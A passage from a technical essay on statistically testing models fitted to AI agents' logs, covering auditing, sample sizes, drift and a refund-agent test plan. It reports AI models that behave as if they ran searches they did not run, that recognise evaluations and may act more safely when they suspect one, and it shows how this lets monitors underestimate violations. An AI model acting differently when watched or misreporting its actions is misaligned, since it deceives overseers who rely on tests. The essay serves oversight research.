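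The 2017 paper proves that for any collection of large subsets, even if there are many and they overlap, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the subsets. One way to build it is to find a subset where the average error exceeds α, shift the predictions there by that error, and repeat. Correcting an error δ in a share γ of the runs lowers the mean squared error by γδ². Since squared error can't fall below zero, the process has to stop.

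In the thousand runs, the first correction would lower the prediction by 38 points in the rare regime. The corrected predictor is no longer a small model, but the analyst can see from its list of corrections where the small model fails.

Subsets with few runs remain a problem because chance alone produces large average errors in them. Multicalibration also concerns one run at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the model predicts pass^k correctly.

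### The cost of searching

A search through many regimes will find apparent errors even in a perfect model. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level for each test falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. A full search involves many more tests. If a log records ten yes/no features, and a regime can require a yes, require a no or ignore each feature, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible regimes, and the threshold rises to about 4.9 standard errors.

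Suppose the model predicts 50% success in a regime and is wrong by 10 percentage points. If runs are independent, the expected discrepancy reaches the threshold at 96 runs for a single test, 228 for 20 tests and about 600 for the full search. The full search covers thousands of times as many regimes as the 20-test case but needs less than three times as many runs per regime. Even so, rare regimes seldom have 600 runs. The correction for multiple tests is stricter than necessary here, because overlapping regimes give correlated results.

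An analyst can instead search one half of the tasks for suspect regimes and test only those few on the other half. The split has to keep all runs of a task together. Splitting halves the data available for the final test, which matters most in the rare regimes.

### An audit that chooses its own cases

When new cases are expensive, an auditor wants to choose each one based on earlier results and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Doing so invalidates ordinary significance tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that remains valid. The paper uses it to test the scores of AI systems, but it also works for fitted behavioural models.

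The hypothesis under test is that the system's average score is at least q in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of cases. The auditor starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets against this. She picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and multiplies her wealth by

P(result if the success rate is q − δ) / P(result if it is q),

where δ sets how bad a failure she is betting on. With q = 0.85 and a bet on 0.5, a failure multiplies her wealth by 3.33 and a success by 0.59. If the true rate is 85%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and at higher rates it is lower.

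A player whose bets are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times her starting wealth, whatever strategy she uses. If the auditor's wealth reaches that level, she can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Searching across many subgroups needs no separate correction for multiple testing, because bets on subgroups where the model performs well tend to lose money.

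Zhou and colleagues improved the bets by estimating the failure rate from earlier cases. They also divided the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, so that losses during the learning period would not undermine the rest of the audit.

The system passes if a second test rejects the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will have settled on a failing subgroup by case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject this hypothesis with useful power before case m. A pass rules out failing subgroups in general only if the strategy is sure to find one eventually when one exists, so a weak auditor will pass a bad system.

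The method was tested on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated results. Accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics but was set lower in chemistry, from 25–40% in the most severe setting to 60–77% in the mildest. In 100 simulated audits of each setting, the version with both improvements detected the failure more often than the other adaptive methods. In some cases, an auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 questions to detect it. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. No method reported a failing subgroup when there was none.

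In a second experiment, a language model extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text to sample the less accurate ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

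These results are encouraging for finding large failures, but they give little evidence about finding rare ones, since chemistry made up 42% of the questions in the simulation and the minimum subgroup size was 5%.

To audit a behavioural model, the auditor would replace q with the model's prediction for each run. In the rare regime of the thousand runs, betting on the true success rate of 52% would multiply her wealth by 4.8 after each failure and by 0.58 after each success, and her wealth would reach 20 in fewer than ten runs on average. She would need a way to produce such runs, for instance by deliberately breaking a tool.

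The bets are fair only if the model's parameters come from other data and each run uses a new task. If the bettor reran a task that had just failed, a second failure would be more likely than the model predicts, and her wealth would grow even if the model's success rate for the regime was right.

An auditor would have to limit what counts as a subgroup. Most agents have some tasks they never complete. If any 5% of the tasks can be a subgroup, she could reject almost every agent and almost every small model.

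### Errors that change a decision

A general objection to all these tests is that every small model is false, so with a large enough log they will reject any of them. Fudenberg and colleagues write that most sets of models are "at least slightly misspecified". Penalties for complexity don't solve the problem. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, the neural network beat the 22-parameter model on AIC despite having more than 3,000 parameters, because with millions of answers the penalty made little difference. Even in the thousand runs, a test on the 950 ordinary ones rejects the 90% prediction (z = 2.1) for an error of 2 percentage points.

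The objection is right about tests of whether a model is exactly true, but an operator needs to know whether the error is large enough to change what she should do. Suppose a failed run costs $50, and for $10 she can have a person supervise the run and prevent the failure. Supervision is worth paying for if the agent fails more than 20% of the time. The one-rate model predicts a 10% failure rate everywhere, so she never pays for supervision. That is the right decision for ordinary runs, where the agent fails 8% of the time. In the rare regime, however, it fails 48% of the time, and going without supervision costs her an average of $14 more per run than supervising would.

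This standard requires a known decision, which is a difficulty for METR's curve because its readers have many different purposes.

The standard also requires the confidence interval for the failure rate to lie entirely above or below 20%. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough to clear a model. For the ordinary runs, the interval is about 6% to 10%, so the operator can rely on the model's advice. For the 50 rare runs, it is 34% to 63%, so she should ignore the advice. With only five rare runs, two of them failures, the interval would be 5% to 85%, and she couldn't decide either way.

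## Tests before a model is used for prediction or oversight

The tests a behavioural model needs depend on whether people use it to summarise past runs, predict new ones or decide when a person should step in.

### What each use requires

A summary describes only the runs in the log. Its readers need to know which agents, harness versions, kinds of task and dates the log covers, which runs it leaves out, and how large the model's errors are in each regime. For example, residuals by task length would show readers of METR's chart that the curve fits tasks of 2 to 30 minutes badly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a pass rate can hide failures that would be catastrophic in deployment, so someone should also read a sample of the runs.

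Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized" accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Predictions are about runs outside the log, so the relevant figure is generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain.

To test a model's predictions, the analyst holds out whatever will be new when the model is in use. If the tasks will be new, she leaves out whole task families. If the harness will be new, she leaves out every run from one harness, and if only the dates will be new, she leaves out the latest months. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. The amount of evidence also depends on how many task families, harnesses or months are left out in turn. An analyst with 50,000 runs from four harnesses has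 only four tests of how well the model carries over to a new harness.

Predictions should come with the limits of the logged data, such as the longest task, the largest payment, and the tools and permissions the agent had. METR does this for task length by warning about time horizons above 16 hours.

A model used for oversight needs accurate probabilities near the alarm threshold, because only errors that cross the threshold change the operator's decision. If a check by a person costs $2 and prevents a violation that would cost $200, the threshold is 1%. If the model predicts 0.5% when the true risk is 3%, the operator skips a check that should have been made, whereas a prediction of 40% when the true risk is 20% still leads to the correct decision to check.

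For each regime, the operator also needs the miss rate (the share of violations that raise no alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe runs that raise one). A monitor that catches 95 of 100 violations has an overall miss rate of 5%, but if a rare regime produced only five of those violations, the monitor could have missed all five.

Oversight needs a rule for situations that the log doesn't cover, because a fitted formula gives a probability for any input, even a payment ten times larger than any on record. The safest rule is to call in a person whenever the agent has a new tool, a value lies outside the logged range, or the regime has too few runs. This rule can't catch new features that the log has no field for.

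### How many runs a rare regime needs

To be 95% confident that an agent's violation rate in some regime is below 1%, an operator needs 299 independent runs in that regime without a violation. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299.

If a regime makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of about 15,000 runs will include 299 from it on average, but about half of such samples will fall short. A 95% chance of getting enough requires about 16,400 runs. Sampling rare regimes deliberately takes far fewer runs. If the log marks the regime and is large enough, testers can pick out its runs. Otherwise they have to create the situation, for instance by making a tool fail.

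Requiring zero violations rejects many good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.25% has only a 47% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. Allowing up to two violations in 628 runs gives the same confidence and raises the agent's chance of passing to 79%. The operator has to choose between these rules in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

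The runs should also be on different tasks, since runs of the same task tend to agree. At worst, ten runs on each of 30 tasks count as only 30 observations. Even if none of them shows a violation, as many as 9.5% of tasks could lead to one.

Estimating a monitor's miss rate takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of violations, a tester needs 29 violations, all of which the monitor flags. If 1% of runs in the regime end in a violation, collecting 29 takes about 2,900 runs from that regime, or about 145,000 runs sampled at random from all traffic if the regime makes up 2% of it. Choosing situations that tend to provoke violations is quicker, but the result applies only to the kinds of violation those situations provoke.

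Deliberate sampling changes the mix of regimes, so the analyst has to weight the results by each regime's share of ordinary traffic. Suppose 2% of traffic falls in a regime where the violation rate is 3%, and the rate elsewhere is 0.2%. A sample with equal numbers from both has a rate of 1.6%, while the rate in ordinary traffic is 0.26%. The analyst should also use these weights when fitting the model, since the parameters of a misspecified model depend on the mix.

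Someone also has to decide which runs contain violations. Developers often give this job to an AI model, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for its mistakes. If this judge flags a share T of true violations and a share F of innocent runs, an agent with violation rate R will have a flagged rate of

F + (T − F)·R.

People label a small sample to estimate T and F, and the judge labels a large one. The agent passes if its flagged rate is below the rate the formula gives for the permitted violation rate by more than a margin for sampling error in the flagged rate and in the estimates of T and F.

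One of Feng and colleagues' illustrations uses a limit of 25%, but at a limit of 1% the judge may save no work. If the judge flags 90% of violating runs (T) and 2% of innocent runs (F), it flags 2.88% of runs from an agent exactly at the limit and 2% from an agent that never commits a violation. To give the violation-free agent even a 50% chance of passing, people would have to label about 675 innocent runs, however many runs the judge labelled. Checking 299 of the agent's runs by hand would take less work, and the violation-free agent would be certain to pass.

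### Why logs may not represent deployment

These sample sizes are adequate only if the logged runs resemble later runs, and selective logging can make them differ. If a system keeps every run with a violation but only one in ten of the others, an agent with a 1% violation rate will have a rate of about 9% in its log. An analyst can correct for this if she knows how the system chose the runs, but she can't correct for runs that had no chance of being stored, such as those that crashed before writing a record.

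Combining logs from several harnesses is a problem if their records mean different things. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs that this can happen even when the records share a format. If one harness counts a retry as a new step and another doesn't, the same behaviour will produce two different Markov chains.

Some of the best measurements of the gap between tests and deployment come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new AI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they compared these forecasts with the actual rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, but left out business customers, coding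 agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those.

The simulation's forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases, and were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They helped most where rates did change, and were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

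The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A behavioural model fitted to test runs carries the same risk if the test harness differs from the deployed one.

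Agents can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations that began with real users' messages. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of records and found that models recognised tests less accurately. Across 12 AI models, the AUROC for telling tests from deployment ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance). The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Recognition can also increase during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In September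 2025, OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research reported that the rate of awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what an agent does. *SayDo* (2026) tests AI models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. However, *SayDo* does not find that awareness systematically influences outcomes, and the difference may arise because the models suspect a test more often when the danger is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

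*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Suppose an agent commits violations in 2% of the runs it believes are real work and 0.2% of those it believes are tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its violation rate in tests is then 0.38%, so it has a 32% chance of completing 299 test runs without a violation. At the 2% rate, that chance would be 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.38% rate.

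### Updates and refitting

A behavioural model fitted to the right runs can still go out of date. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers may change an AI model's weights, safety rules or serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call. In a survey of 27 AI product companies reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that updates to AI models improved their products.

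Requesting a fixed version of an AI model does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from the same fixed version in June and August 2026. One measure of bias had halved by August, while a related one was unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in May and none in June with the same version of GPT-4o. It attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but this is an inference from eight runs in each month.

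The simplest measure of drift, from *RADE* (2026), is the share of requests whose type of outcome differs between two versions of an agent, such as an answer in one and a refusal in the other. But outcomes also vary between runs of the same version. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every request, two runs of the same version will differ on 18% of requests on average, so a difference of 18% after an update would be no evidence of drift.

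In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compares an AI model with itself to measure how much difference to expect from noise. He also tests whether the method detects changes of known size. When it finds no change, he states the size of change it could have missed, which is often large. For example, an operator needs about 430 runs from before an update and 430 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10% in a given regime.

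Kaplan trained two small open AI models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score did not change, although some of the seven traits behind it clearly shifted. One of the models can reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. These results show that the reasoning setting is part of the agent, and that an operator who switches it off to save money can't rely on a behavioural model fitted with it on. They don't show how often updates change agents, because Kaplan produced the drift on purpose and tested only chat answers.

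If the AI model, its reasoning setting, the prompt, the tools, the permissions or the harness changes, the operator should treat the result as a new agent until tests show otherwise. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict form of this rule, in which a new version of the AI model suspends the agent and invalidates the monitor's old baseline until new tests are complete.

When the agent is updated, the analyst can keep the model's old parameters if runs of the new version show that the errors stay within the permitted limits in every regime. If the failure rate has risen by a similar factor in every regime, adjusting a single parameter may be enough. If it has risen in some regimes and fallen in others, the analyst has to refit the model to runs of the new version and repeat the tests.

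A behavioural model also needs rechecking when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent is the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than between successive AI models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Checks should therefore run on a schedule as well as after announced updates. They need to include some runs in which the monitor did not intervene, because its alerts can change the behaviour it is meant to predict.

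### What current guidance asks for

Most current guidance covers testing AI systems, not testing the behavioural models fitted to their logs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on evaluating language models and agents, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. A best-practice document for evaluators by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other documents for agentic evaluations. In its summary of Keller and colleagues' work, NIST does recommend fitting statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question, but it says that they help "when well specified", which is the condition most in doubt for models fitted to agents' logs.

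Monitoring after release is even less developed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that best practices and validated methods are only beginning to emerge. It lists detecting drift as an unsolved challenge and how often to monitor as an open question.

The closest match is a banking document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US regulators. It covers quantitative methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates. It describes testing a model on data from outside the fitting sample and from later periods, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it for deterioration. When results deviate meaningfully from expectations, a bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating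 or rebuilding the model. The guidance also warns that a sound model becomes risky when people use it for a purpose other than the intended one.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but still applies to traditional statistical models. Read literally, it could cover a Markov chain fitted to the logs of a bank's AI agent, but not the agent itself. The guidance is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and sets no numerical pass marks.

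### A test plan for a refund agent

The plan below combines methods from this and earlier sections and applies them to an invented case. It is not an established standard, and a different business would need different limits.

A shop has an AI agent that reads refund requests and proposes payments. A logistic formula uses the amount and the number of earlier refusals to predict the risk that a proposal breaks the refund policy. The shop wants to pay automatically when the predicted risk is below 1% and have staff check the rest. A check costs $2 and an improper refund costs $200. The log has 20,000 runs on different requests over three months, and staff checked every proposal.

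Before testing, the shop writes down its regimes: ordinary requests, refunds over $500, requests after an earlier refusal, and requests where the order lookup failed. It then works through the steps in order, starting with those that need no new data.

| Step | Test | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Look for the amount, tool errors, permissions and software versions in every run | Nothing missing | Repair the logging and collect new runs |
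| 2. Residuals | Compare predicted and actual improper proposals in each regime | No difference larger than chance would produce | Add the missing variable, or have staff check the whole regime |
| 3. Held-out runs | Refit without the latest month, then without each product category, and predict the runs left out | With 95% confidence, under 1% of proposals without an alarm are improper | Have staff check new categories, or refit more often |
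| 4. Rare regimes | Where the log has too few runs, create requests until 628 proposals raise no alarm | At most two of the 628 are improper | Have staff check the whole regime |
| 5. Alarms | In each regime, collect 29 improper proposals from outside the fitting data, and several hundred proper ones | All 29 raise an alarm, and at most 10% of the proper ones do | Change the formula and repeat with new cases |
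| 6. Live trial | Run the monitor for a month while staff still check every proposal | The limit in step 3 holds in every regime, and at most 10% of proper proposals raise an alarm | Keep full checks in the regimes that fail |
| 7. Release | Pay proposals without an alarm, but have staff check a random sample from each regime | The same limits hold | Return to full checks |

Step 5 is necessary because only about 0.5% of all proposals are improper, so a monitor that never raised an alarm could meet the 1% limit. If a monitor missed 10% of violations and flagged 10% of proper proposals, checks and missed violations would cost the shop about 31 cents per request, compared with $1 for paying every request automatically and $2 for checking every request.

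Suppose the log passes step 1. In step 2, the total matches, with 100 improper proposals predicted and 100 observed. But in the 400 runs with a failed lookup, the formula predicted 1.6 improper proposals and the log contains 12, because the formula has no term for tool errors. At that 3% rate, automatic payment after a failed lookup costs an average of $6 per request, three times as much as a check. The shop adds a term for failed lookups, and every proposal that follows one now raises an alarm. A log of only 1,000 runs would have contained about 20 failed lookups, with a 54% chance that none led to an improper proposal. In that case the residuals would have looked fine, and the shop would have found the error only in step 4.

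The revised formula passes step 3. The log has only 150 refunds over $500 that raised no alarm. None was improper, but the true rate could still be as high as 2%, so testers write new requests for step 4. One of the 628 proposals is improper, so the formula passes step 4. It also passes step 5.

In the live trial, however, 9 of the 320 large refunds that raised no alarm are improper (2.8%, 95% interval 1.3% to 5.3%), so the regime fails. The agent may have recognised the testers' requests as tests, or real customers may do something that the testers didn't, such as attaching altered receipts. The shop can add such receipts to the test requests and see whether the rate rises to about 3%. Until the shop knows the cause, it automates only refunds of $500 or less, and staff check the rest.

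Some months later, the provider updates the AI model. The shop returns to full checks and replays a fixed set of requests from each regime. The overall rate of improper proposals, weighted by traffic, is still 0.5%. But the rate has risen from 0.8% to 4% for requests that follow an earlier refusal, which make up 5% of the total, and fallen from 0.48% to 0.32% for the rest. The old formula would still predict about 0.8% after a refusal and would not flag most of these cases, so the shop has to refit it and repeat the tests before automatic payments resume.
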